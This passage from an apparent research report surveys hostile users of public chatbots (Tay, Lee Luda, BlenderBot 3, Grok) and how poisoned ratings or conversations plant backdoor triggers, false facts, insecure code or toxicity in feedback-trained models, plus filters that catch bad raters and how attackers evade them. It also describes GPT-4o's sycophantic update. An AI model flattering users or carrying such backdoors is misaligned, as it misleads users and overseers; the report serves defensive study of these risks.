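Lee also argued that developers have to test such systems with many people "and often in public forums". Tay's release supports testing with many people, since the public found within a day a flaw that Microsoft's user studies had missed. But finding the flaw only required letting strangers talk to the bot, and Microsoft also showed the replies to the whole of Twitter and planned for the conversations to shape the bot's later behaviour.

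Miller and colleagues would have preferred an experiment on volunteers, with controlled input and oversight like that of the boards that review university research on people. But volunteers might have been too polite to discover the command. Gray Swan's later competitions avoided this problem by paying people to attack simulated deployments, so bystanders weren't exposed to the results.

### The comparison with XiaoIce

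Microsoft had reason to be confident because its chatbot XiaoIce, released in China in 2014, had some 40 million users by the time Tay launched. Lee writes that the company wanted to know whether a similar bot would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment". BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan and had never seen anything like the attack on Tay.

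Culture may explain some of the difference, but the setting could explain just as much. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times description of people who message XiaoIce on their phones when they are heartbroken or have lost a job. Such a user has little reason to trick the bot, and no audience if the trick works. On Twitter, a screenshot of Tay's worst reply could entertain thousands of people. Lee also doesn't say whether XiaoIce had a similar command, or how often users tried to misuse it. XiaoIce's record was therefore poor evidence about what would happen on Twitter, however many users it had.

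### Lee Luda

The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched the chatbot Lee Luda, or Iruda, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. The bot played a 20-year-old college student. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* reports that it attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* describes users who swapped suggestions for turning the bot into a "sex slave", and others who coaxed it into insulting minorities. When the word "lesbian" came up, for example, the bot said it hated lesbians.

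The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) described the bot as "taught hate speech". Scatter Lab, the company behind it, said Luda had learned the abuse from its original training data, not from users after launch. This is fairly credible, because it moves the blame from the users to the company. A Korean AI association agreed that the company had not cleaned and selected the data properly, though Asia Economy's *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* shows that the association also criticised users. The users had therefore drawn out abuse that was already in the model.

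Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said that the abuse was "fully expected" and that keywords could not block all of it, Asia Economy reports. The company launched the service anyway and suspended it after 20 days.

The training data caused a separate privacy problem. Verdict reports that Scatter Lab was accused of taking 9.4 billion messages on the chat platform KakaoTalk from 600,000 people without their permission, through two of its other apps. South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations. Users also sued, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a June 2025 judgment by a Seoul court, which was appealed. Defences against hostile users would not have protected the people whose messages Scatter Lab used, many of whom may never have talked to Luda. The company brought back a retrained Luda in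 October 2022, according to Asia Economy's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. Within days, Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, reported that it repeated Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. The bot could not have learned this behavior from the public in that time, although Meta had advertised it as a chatbot that would learn from them. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, explain in a footnote that "the model is not updated online", and that Meta trains on the collected conversations later, in large batches. Users could steer the bot, because it could search the web and keep notes on the person it was talking to, but this did not change the model itself.

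Meta seems to have prepared for hostile users more carefully than Microsoft had. A classifier and a keyword list checked every user message and bot reply, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. Users also had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. That is an odd condition for a test, because it forbids some of the most informative behaviour and probably stops few trolls.

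Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the release in a note at the top of Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She pointed out that users had flagged only 0.11% of the bot's replies as inappropriate. But many users never flag anything. When paid raters later judged a sample of replies for *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), they found 1.1% inappropriate, about ten times the rate users had flagged.

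Hostile users made Meta's bot behave worse. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a classifier had flagged more than 5% of the user's messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. Raters found 2.4% of the bot's replies inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.6% in the others. But ordinary conversations were far more common, and applying both rates to all 2.8 million replies in the sample period suggests that more than a third of the inappropriate ones went to people who were not being hostile.

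Meta kept collecting conversations from its open test for months. Roughly 30% of the participants were adversarial or abusive, but training in batches gave Meta's researchers time to filter out hostile material first. Raters judged 94.4% of the replies from the resulting model, BlenderBot 3x, to be good, compared with 85.3% for the original.

### Grok

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk blamed manipulation by users, writing the next day that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", according to PolitiFact.

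In its own account, posted late that Friday, xAI blamed an update to software upstream of the language model. The account, reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), said the update activated outdated code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds that the instructions behind the incident included the line "You tell it like it is". According to KnowTechie, xAI also mentioned an "unintended action" that added prompts telling Grok to reject political correctness.

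If xAI's account is right, manipulation was at most a small part of the cause. Some users surely encouraged Grok, but xAI's code and instructions made it imitate what it read on X, and most people who had written those posts were presumably not trying to influence a chatbot. xAI also describes the fault as independent of the model, so users had not retrained it. Outsiders cannot check this account, which is a company's description of its own failure, and Grok's replies don't help. PolitiFact records one from the same evening that attributed the problem to "an earlier model iteration", which doesn't fit xAI's later account.

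While deleting the posts, xAI said it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). Eight years earlier, Miller and colleagues had asked for offensive output to be stopped before publication.

### The missing logs

Of these four developers, only Meta released a large set of conversations from its public test. ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* offers more than 353,000 conversations, with over 155,000 pieces of feedback. Researchers can use these data to estimate how often BlenderBot 3 failed, and with what kind of user. The data come only from people who agreed to share them, and trolls may have been more or less willing than others to agree.

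The evidence about Tay is mostly screenshots, which people save because they are shocking and can crop. Exploring Possibility Space reports that some of the pictures in the press seemed to come from the trolls, so a missing "repeat after me" might only mean that somebody had cropped it out. Screenshots can show that Tay posted something offensive, but they don't show how many of its 95,000 tweets were offensive, and they often don't show the cause. For Luda, Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reports that Scatter Lab decided to destroy both the database and the model once the official investigations ended. That was good for the people whose messages were in the database, but it also meant that nobody could later test the company's explanation on the original model.

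These chatbots are well known because they failed in public. A bot that strangers tried to corrupt without success would hardly make the news, so a developer cannot use the famous failures to estimate how likely an open release is to end in sabotage.

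## How much can a few hostile users change a model that learns from feedback?

In laboratory experiments, a few hundred hostile ratings have changed how a small language model answers questions on a narrow subject. Making a model worse for everyone takes much more. These experiments are better evidence than Tay of what hostile users can do to a model's training, because it's unclear from the public record whether Tay learned from its users. But they all simplify real training, and their results conflict on whether an attacker needs a certain number of bad examples or a certain share of the data. If attackers need a certain share, a service with millions of honest users is much harder to attack.

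### How ratings change a model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe a common way to train a chatbot on preference feedback. Developers first train the model on sample conversations. People then compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any reply. If two replies score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices. Finally, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so a dishonest choice affects the chatbot only by distorting the scores.

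Some methods leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of replies. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single replies marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) give three reasons developers had to think that public feedback was fairly safe, then challenge them. First, honest ratings should dilute those of one bad user. Second, earlier research suggested that preference training mostly changes a model's tone and style, not its factual knowledge. Third, users cannot write the replies they rate, so if a chatbot never claims that a certain bank has failed, nobody can give that claim a thumbs up.

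### An attacker who can only write prompts and rate replies

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* has no more access than an ordinary user. To get a false claim into the training data, the attacker writes prompts that sometimes produce the false answer and sometimes the normal one, then approves the false answers. The prompts need to produce both because approving a reply the model would have given anyway changes the model little. Such prompts also work on GPT-5, a much stronger model than those the researchers trained. It gave the false answer 43% of the time.

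Hillel and colleagues mainly trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and checked their results on a second model of similar size. Of the 2,000 examples in the standard training set, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. To find an upper limit, the researchers first put false claims directly into the training data, which an ordinary user could not do. They then repeated the attack using only prompts and ratings.

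| Attacker's access and aim | Bad answer chosen from two options | Bad answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to training data: false claims | 97% | 93% |
| Ordinary user: facts about invented animals | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts (5% before) | Only with far more poisoned data |
| Ordinary user: false financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | Only with far more poisoned data |
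| Ordinary user: insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The results for an ordinary user are weaker than they first look. A model guessing between two options would pick the bad one half the time, so at 51% or 53% the model had stopped favouring the right answer but had not clearly adopted the wrong one. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animals or the news, the model went back to its old answers, even after training on 5,000 examples, 2,000 of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

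More worryingly, the model also learned to write insecure code. In 60% of its answers to open coding tasks, it switched off a standard check that a program is connected to the right server. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier to teach than the invented animal, which contradicted what the model had learned before, because the model could already write the code either way and training only had to make the insecure version more likely.

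Other researchers have seen the same gap between preferring a bad answer and giving one. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment that poisoned 10% of the preference pairs. After DPO training, two models preferred the attacker's reply in about 99% of the poisoned pairs but produced the attacker's kind of reply to new prompts only 30% and 7% of the time. Hillel and colleagues' own attack also became much weaker when they switched from KTO to DPO, with effects of about 11% on two-way choices and 5% on open questions. They call these effects comparable to the KTO results, which seems to overstate the similarity.

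The training also differed somewhat from what a commercial developer does. The researchers simulated the feedback logs, gave a single attacker a tenth of all the feedback, and tested no defences. A real service would have many more ratings and probably some filtering. However, when the researchers diluted 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all change the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is about other things and does not reverse the change. If so, an obscure subject would make a better target than a popular one, because few honest users would rate a correct answer about it.

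### Poisoned comparisons

Rando and Tramèr studied an attacker who has a more dangerous aim and is better placed to achieve it. This attacker is a paid annotator who writes prompts and compares replies. The annotator plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger. Here the trigger is a secret word that would make the chatbot comply with any harmful request. The annotator adds the word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful reply as the better one.

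The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, it gave the safer reply the higher score in about 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 212 of the comparisons, or 0.5%, lowered this to about 43% when the trigger was present. The model's accuracy did not fall on prompts without the trigger, so an ordinary test would have missed the damage.

Corrupting the chatbot took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model. The backdoor reached the final 7- and 13-billion-parameter models only when at least 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100, were poisoned. A backdoor limited to the subject of murder needed 3%. Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker loses control in the last stage of training, when the reward model scores the chatbot's new replies. They also suspect that training on human feedback tolerates bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

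The researchers thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker, even though some of their assumptions helped the attack. They assumed that the developers would reuse the attacker's prompts in the last stage and that nobody would check the labels. But they used comparisons that other people had already collected, so their attacker could not choose prompts to suit the model under attack.

An attacker who can poison more than one stage of training needs less poisoned data. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, first poisoned 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present. Clean preference training brought that rate close to zero, seemingly removing the backdoor. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons for the reward model also had little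 effect by itself, but combining the two attacks restored the backdoor. The researchers conclude that clean preference training suppresses a backdoor without removing it. A service that trains on its users' conversations as well as their ratings lets an attacker poison both stages, and testing each stage separately could miss the combined effect.

### Abusive conversations

A chatbot can learn directly from what people say to it, without anyone rating its replies. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) studied bots that developers regularly retrain on recent conversations to imitate the human side. The attackers were automated accounts that inserted abuse into their conversations with the bot.

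The researchers attacked two small bots, one they had built themselves and an early version of BlenderBot. With abuse in 1% of conversations, neither bot gave a toxic reply to more than 0.2% of polite messages. At 10%, the most effective attacks raised the rate to about 3%. At 30%, the rate was 22% for their own bot and 8% for BlenderBot. Replies to toxic messages changed much sooner. With abuse in only 1% of conversations, the share of these replies that were toxic rose from under 1% to about 14% for one bot and 5% for the other. These figures are probably too low, because the classifier that counted toxic replies missed about a third of toxic text in tests.

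The researchers also tried to plant a trigger that would make the bot abusive, and their success depended on how repetitive the injected insults were. At a 30% injection rate, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to the trigger only 2% of the time when the insults were varied, but more than 99% of the time when they were more repetitive. A developer could also spot repetition most easily in the data, so an attacker has to choose between teaching the bot effectively and staying hidden.

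A 30% injection rate is close to the share of participants in Meta's BlenderBot 3 test who were adversarial or abusive. The comparison is rough, because the attackers in the main experiment were abusive on every turn, which few real trolls would be. The setup was also far from that of a modern chatbot. The bots had 140 million and 400 million parameters, other chatbots played the honest users, and the researchers did not model any attempt to detect or block hostile accounts.

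### A fixed number or a fixed share

A growing service becomes safer if an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, but not if the attacker needs only a fixed number of examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found strong evidence for a fixed number in one type of attack. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

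The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the about 12 billion tokens used to train a model with 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% of the about 260 billion used to train the largest model. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker might control 0.1% of the data, which at this average length would be about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the largest.

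These were web documents, not feedback, but Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained finished chatbots further on example replies. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed. The table assumes, for illustration, that the same is true of ratings and that 200 hostile ratings are enough, as in the main experiment in *LLM Hypnosis*. It compares this fixed number with the 5% share that Rando and Tramèr needed.

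| Ratings collected | Share that 200 hostile ratings make up | Hostile ratings needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 40,000 | 0.5% | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 0.02% | 50,000 |
| 100 million | 0.0002% | 5 million |

The evidence that attackers of preference training must poison a fixed share of the data, rather than a fixed number of examples, is weaker than it seems. Rando and Tramèr kept the size of their dataset constant, so the number and the share of poisoned examples rose together. In the one run that separated them, two passes through data that was 3% poisoned gave the model more poisoned prompts in total than one pass with 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr took this as a sign that share matters more. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) offers some theoretical support, citing a proof that misleading this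 type of training may take a large set of poisoned preferences.

The attacker's aim probably explains part of the disagreement. When an attacker trains a model to respond to a secret trigger, adding clean data does little to undo it, because no clean document contains the trigger. An attacker who wants to make the model worse in general has to compete with all the clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this second kind of damage by corrupting part of the training text and testing how well models predicted clean text. The loss of quality was roughly *C* × *ε*^*a*, where *ε* is the corrupted share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Under a law like this, the damage from a fixed number of bad documents shrinks as the dataset grows.

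A large service is therefore well protected against trolls who want its chatbot to be rude to everyone, but less protected against someone who wants it to give one bad answer to one unusual question. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into a safe chatbot. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

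### OpenAI's sycophancy problem

Honest users can mislead a developer as well. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, and the company believed its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

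This was an early assessment. The update also gave the model newer data and changed how it used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed, so ratings alone may not have caused the problem. But the episode shows that feedback can go wrong without sabotage. The ratings were sincere, so removing hostile accounts would not have helped.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people at their own expense.

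### Limiting the damage

A delay between collecting feedback and training on it gives developers time to remove bad data. Meta's researchers used it this way with BlenderBot 3. The delay helps only if someone examines the data in the meantime. Some companies now train on feedback much sooner. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes an hour and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. Cursor also describes producing a new version of Composer, its coding agent, every five hours. These schedules leave little time for human review, so the checks have to be mostly automatic.

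Developers can also cap how much one account contributes. If each account could add at most five ratings on a subject, an attacker who needed 200 ratings would have to run 40 accounts, and one who needed 50,000 would have to run 10,000. None of these experiments tested a cap, so the benefit is only a calculation, and it disappears if accounts are free and easy to create. A cap also would not reduce sycophancy, where the bias comes from many people giving a few ratings each.

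Filtering training data works well against careless attackers. When Weeks and colleagues removed toxic examples from the data, the share of polite messages to which their own bot gave toxic replies fell from 22% to zero. The attackers then replaced words with synonyms until a similar filter no longer flagged their examples, and the rate rose to 8%. Adding a second filter on the bot's replies reduced it to 1.7%, though the bot still gave toxic replies to 18% of toxic messages.

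Ratings are harder to filter, because a dishonest thumbs up contains no offensive words. Rando and Tramèr add that developers collect harmful prompts to teach a model to refuse them, so a harmful prompt is not suspicious in itself. They mention the simple precaution of having one person write the prompt and another compare the replies, which would have prevented their attacker from choosing the winning reply. For public feedback, a developer could similarly ignore a user's rating if the user's own prompt supplied the content of the reply. That would block the main method in *LLM Hypnosis*, at least until attackers found less obvious prompts.

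Tests before release find only the problems they check for. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the attack hardly changed scores on a short general knowledge test. Testers will also miss a backdoor unless they happen to use its trigger. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would add a test for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as reasons to stop a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to the impressions of expert testers, who had come closest to noticing the problem.

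A developer that releases a bad model can go back to the previous one. OpenAI saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. It could act within days because the flattery was obvious to people all over the world. A false claim about an obscure company, or a missing security check in one kind of program, might go unnoticed for months. The developer also has to find and remove the ratings that caused the problem, or the next round of training may teach the model the same thing again.

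## Can hostile users be recognised from what they submit?

Filters can find many of the users whose labels keep contradicting everyone else's. They are much worse at recognising users who submit abuse that looks harmless. Filters also throw out a lot of honest feedback. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, because a developer with real feedback seldom knows who was sincere.

Screening the text alone catches very little. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), researchers ran two sets of word rules and a safety model over dialogues written to steer a chatbot towards an attacker's target. The rules removed none of the dialogues and the safety model removed at most 0.6%. A developer therefore also has to compare a user's labels with other evidence, such as other users' labels or a classifier's predictions.

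### Helpers and trolls in SafetyMix

SafetyMix is the 2022 simulation by Ju and colleagues in which trolls raised a classifier's error rate. It is early work, and its classifier is very small, with 128 million parameters. But it tests several filters against the same trolls, so it is easy to see where each one fails.

Each simulated user submits about ten messages and marks each one safe or unsafe. The messages come from a pool of 30,000 that paid workers wrote for an earlier project, so the researchers know the right labels. Half the pool is ordinary text, and the workers wrote the other half to be hard for a classifier, for example by insulting someone without using a rude word.

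Helpers submit ordinary messages and label them correctly. Standard trolls also submit ordinary messages but reverse 80% of the labels, and master trolls reverse the same share on difficult messages. Lazy trolls pick a label at random 80% of the time. Safe trolls label every message safe, and unsafe trolls label every message unsafe. Gaslight trolls submit only difficult abusive messages, which they label safe.

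In each test, half the users were helpers and half were trolls of a single kind. The filters tried to remove the bad data from 200 messages before the classifier trained on them. Ju and colleagues then measured the classifier's errors on 1,000 clean messages, giving safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so guessing would give a 50% error rate.

### Filtering by message and by user

Removal by example checks each message separately. The filter has no list of correct labels, so it checks the users' data against itself. It splits the training messages into parts (three in the code that Ju and colleagues released) and trains a classifier on all but one. The classifier then predicts the labels in the remaining part, and the filter removes each message whose predicted label differs from the user's. The filter repeats this for every part and cleans a small validation set in a similar way. The final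 classifier trains on what is left. With standard trolls, this reduced the error rate from 31% to 19%.

This method ignores who sent a message. Even if nine of a user's ten labels look wrong, the filter evaluates the tenth without considering the others. Removal by user instead counts how often the predictions disagree with each person's labels, then discards everything from anyone above a threshold. It did worse, with an error rate of 23%. Even a standard troll labels one message in five correctly, so removal by user discarded some good data. It also kept all the bad data from trolls just below the threshold.

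The combined filter discards all data from the worst users, then removes suspicious messages from everyone else. It reduced the error rate to 12%. Perfect removal of the trolls' bad data would have reduced it to 8%. That is higher than the 4% error rate when all users were helpers, because the classifier would have had less data to learn from.

Ju and colleagues also tried a soft score, which takes account of a user's record without banning anyone. Trust in a message is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the user chose. The score is:

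score = *α* × (trust in this message) + (1 − *α*) × (average trust in the same user's other messages)

Suppose *α* is 0.5, trust in the message is 0.7, and average trust in the user's other messages is 0.3. The score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the other messages averaged 0.9, the score would be 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.6, the filter would remove the message in the first case and keep it in the second, although trust in the message itself is 0.7 in both. The score depends only on the message when *α* is 1, and only on the user's other messages when *α* is 0.

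The soft score gave an error rate of 15% with standard trolls. When all the users were helpers, the error rate stayed at 4% with the soft score, but rose to 5% with the combined filter and 6% with removal by user.

| Trolls (half of all users) | Error with no filter | Removal by example | Removal by user | Combined filter | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
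| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined filter achieved its 12% by discarding a lot of good data. Against standard trolls, 54% of the messages it removed were bad (its precision), and it removed 83% of all the bad messages (its recall). If "bad" here means mislabelled, as it appears to, then about 80 of the 200 messages were bad, and the filter caught 66 of them. It also discarded about 57 of the 120 correctly labelled messages. Of the 77 messages left, about 18% had wrong labels, compared with 40% at the start. The classifier learned more from this smaller, cleaner set than from all 200 messages. Against safe trolls, the filter caught 96% of the bad messages, but its precision was only 40%.

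### Why gaslight trolls get through

Against gaslight trolls, five of the six filters in the study made the classifier perform worse than it did with no filter. The sixth, which blends the users' labels with the classifier's own predictions and removes nothing, made no difference.

These filters check a label against what a classifier has learned from other users. When half the users submit mildly worded abuse marked safe, the classifier learns that mildly worded abuse is safe, so its predictions match the trolls' labels. Helpers submit only ordinary messages, so nobody corrects this by supplying difficult unsafe messages with the right label. Ju and colleagues think this is part of the explanation.

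The precision and recall figures fit this explanation. Removal by example caught only 12% of the trolls' messages, and 71% of what it removed was good data. Much of that good data was probably unsafe text that helpers had labelled correctly but the misled classifier took to be safe. If so, the filter was removing examples that could have corrected the classifier.

Removal by user had a precision of 100% against gaslight trolls, so it discarded no helpers, and it caught 63% of the trolls' messages. Yet it produced the highest error rate in the table. The paper does not explain why. The figures are averages over ten runs on very small datasets, so the result may be partly due to chance.

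Real users sometimes behave rather like gaslight trolls. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied praise and complaints in two large collections of chat logs. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In the examples the researchers read, some users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused, in some cases to encourage it to go further. These users may not have been thinking about training, but a developer who trains on their praise teaches the model that its harmful answers were good.

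### The test on BlenderBot 3 conversations

Ju and colleagues also tried their filters on real messages the public had sent to BlenderBot 3. Three paid raters read each of 527 messages from 81 conversations, and a majority vote decided whether it was a good response. Every message counted as safe by default, as a gaslight troll's messages would.

The soft score separated good messages from bad ones better than judging each message on its own, at several values of *α*. The researchers report this as precision-recall curves and give no single figure for the improvement.

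The soft score probably worked here because it relied on a safety classifier that the people in these conversations had no influence on. The classifier came from an earlier project and had learned from other labelled examples. In the gaslight simulation, by contrast, trolls had supplied half of the checking classifier's training data. A developer who wants to filter public feedback therefore needs some data that the public did not provide.

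However, the raters judged only whether a message was a good response. Most of the poor messages were off topic, nonsensical or faulty in some other way, rather than rude, so some of the people the soft score identified were probably just bored or confused. The test did not measure whether the score could detect dishonest ratings.

Xu and colleagues came closer to that when they applied removal by user to real thumbs up and thumbs down from the same chatbot. They trained a classifier to predict whether paid raters would call a reply good. Trained on 94,428 unfiltered public ratings, it was right 80.7% of the time, and filtering raised this to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 labels from paid workers gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered public ratings gave 89.2%. Buying about a quarter as many labels therefore helped far more than filtering the free ones. Paid workers also supplied the test answers,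 which favours a classifier trained on their labels, but the gap is large.

### Comparing raters on shared messages

The SafetyMix filters compare each user with the crowd, so they depend on the crowd being mostly right. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposes a method that can work even when most users are hostile. It borrows from essay marking, where giving the same essay to several examiners shows how much harsher some are than others. In Ilagan's simulation, 50 users label 200 chat messages and each message goes to five users, so each user labels 20 on average.

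A statistical method called latent class analysis then sorts the messages into two groups, A and B, without using their text. For each user, it estimates the chance that they would mark a message safe if it were in A, and the chance if it were in B. It uses these estimates to work out which group each message probably belongs to, then uses the groups to improve the estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

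Ilagan gives an example in which 70% of messages belong to group A. User 1 marks 91% of group A safe and 14% of group B. User 2 marks 35% of group A safe and 73% of group B. Suppose User 1 marks a new message safe and User 2 marks it unsafe. The two groups then compare as follows:

- Group A: 0.7 × 0.91 × 0.65 = 0.414
- Group B: 0.3 × 0.14 × 0.27 = 0.011

The message has about a 97% probability of belonging to group A. The two users disagree, but both labels are evidence for the same group because User 2 tends to say the opposite of User 1.

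The numbers cannot show which group is safe. The labels fit equally well if A is safe, User 1 is a helper and User 2 is a troll, or if A is unsafe and the users' roles are reversed. Ilagan settles this by assuming that most messages are safe, so the larger group must be the safe one. This is reasonable when people rate a chatbot's own replies, since a decent chatbot should be safe more than half the time. The assumption could fail in a small batch, and it would fail if trolls could choose what gets rated. In SafetyMix's gaslight test, trolls supplied half of the messages, all unsafe, and some of the helpers' messages were unsafe too, so the larger group would have been the unsafe one.

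When the assumption holds, a consistent hostile majority does little harm. In one test, 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels. I estimate that a majority vote among five randomly chosen users would be wrong on about 98% of messages, but Ilagan's method recovered the labels with high accuracy.

Random labels hurt the method more than reversed ones. If a troll is wrong 95% of the time, the method can reverse the labels and learn as much as it would from a helper who is right 95% of the time. A guesser is equally likely to mark a message safe in either group, so the guess gives no information about which group the message belongs to. When 90% of the users are guessers, about 58% of the messages go to five guessers and no helper. In Ilagan's tests with users like this, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. In SafetyMix, by contrast,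 lazy trolls did the least damage, because the classifier could not make use of reversed labels.

The method also requires each user to label about five times as many messages as the SafetyMix approach would, and some of these may come from other people's private conversations. There must be at least twice as many messages as users. Organisers must leave out anyone who gives the same answer every time, which removes safe trolls and unsafe trolls but can also remove honest people. If 10% of messages are unsafe and each user labels 20, about one user in eight will receive only safe messages and, if they make no mistakes, will mark them all safe.

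Ilagan did not run the SafetyMix filters for comparison, and the simulated trolls behaved the same way on every subject. A saboteur who labelled honestly on all subjects but one would look reliable, and attacks on a single obscure subject need the least poisoned feedback.

### Newer methods for unreliable raters

Researchers now use similar ideas in preference training. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate each annotator's reliability from comparisons that several people have judged. They then give more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. Their method treated 29% of 10,461 comparisons as ties and left them out, whereas a plain vote treated 12% as ties. Most of their test scores improved, though a few fell slightly. One model's win rate on a set of hard questions rose from 43.7% to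 46.6%.

The annotators in these datasets were inconsistent, but nobody had set out to sabotage the data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* points to the same gap in research on training from a fixed set of preferences, where most defences deal with random noise rather than deliberate sabotage. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, a common approach gives each annotator one reliability number for all contexts. A single number poorly describes both a saboteur who lies about one subject and an honest person who knows a lot about one subject but little about others.

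Newcomers can also look unreliable. Huang and colleagues found that most of the lowest-scoring annotators had labelled too few comparisons for their scores to be stable. On a public website, where many people leave one or two ratings, this would make a large share of honest users look unreliable.

### Sincere people whom filters remove

To test a filter properly, researchers need data in which somebody has identified the bad contributors and kept their answers. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two usable. In one, 123 people had judged 350 items for harmful language, and the organisers had classed 19 of the people as spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers had answered questions about their work, and 40 were spammers.

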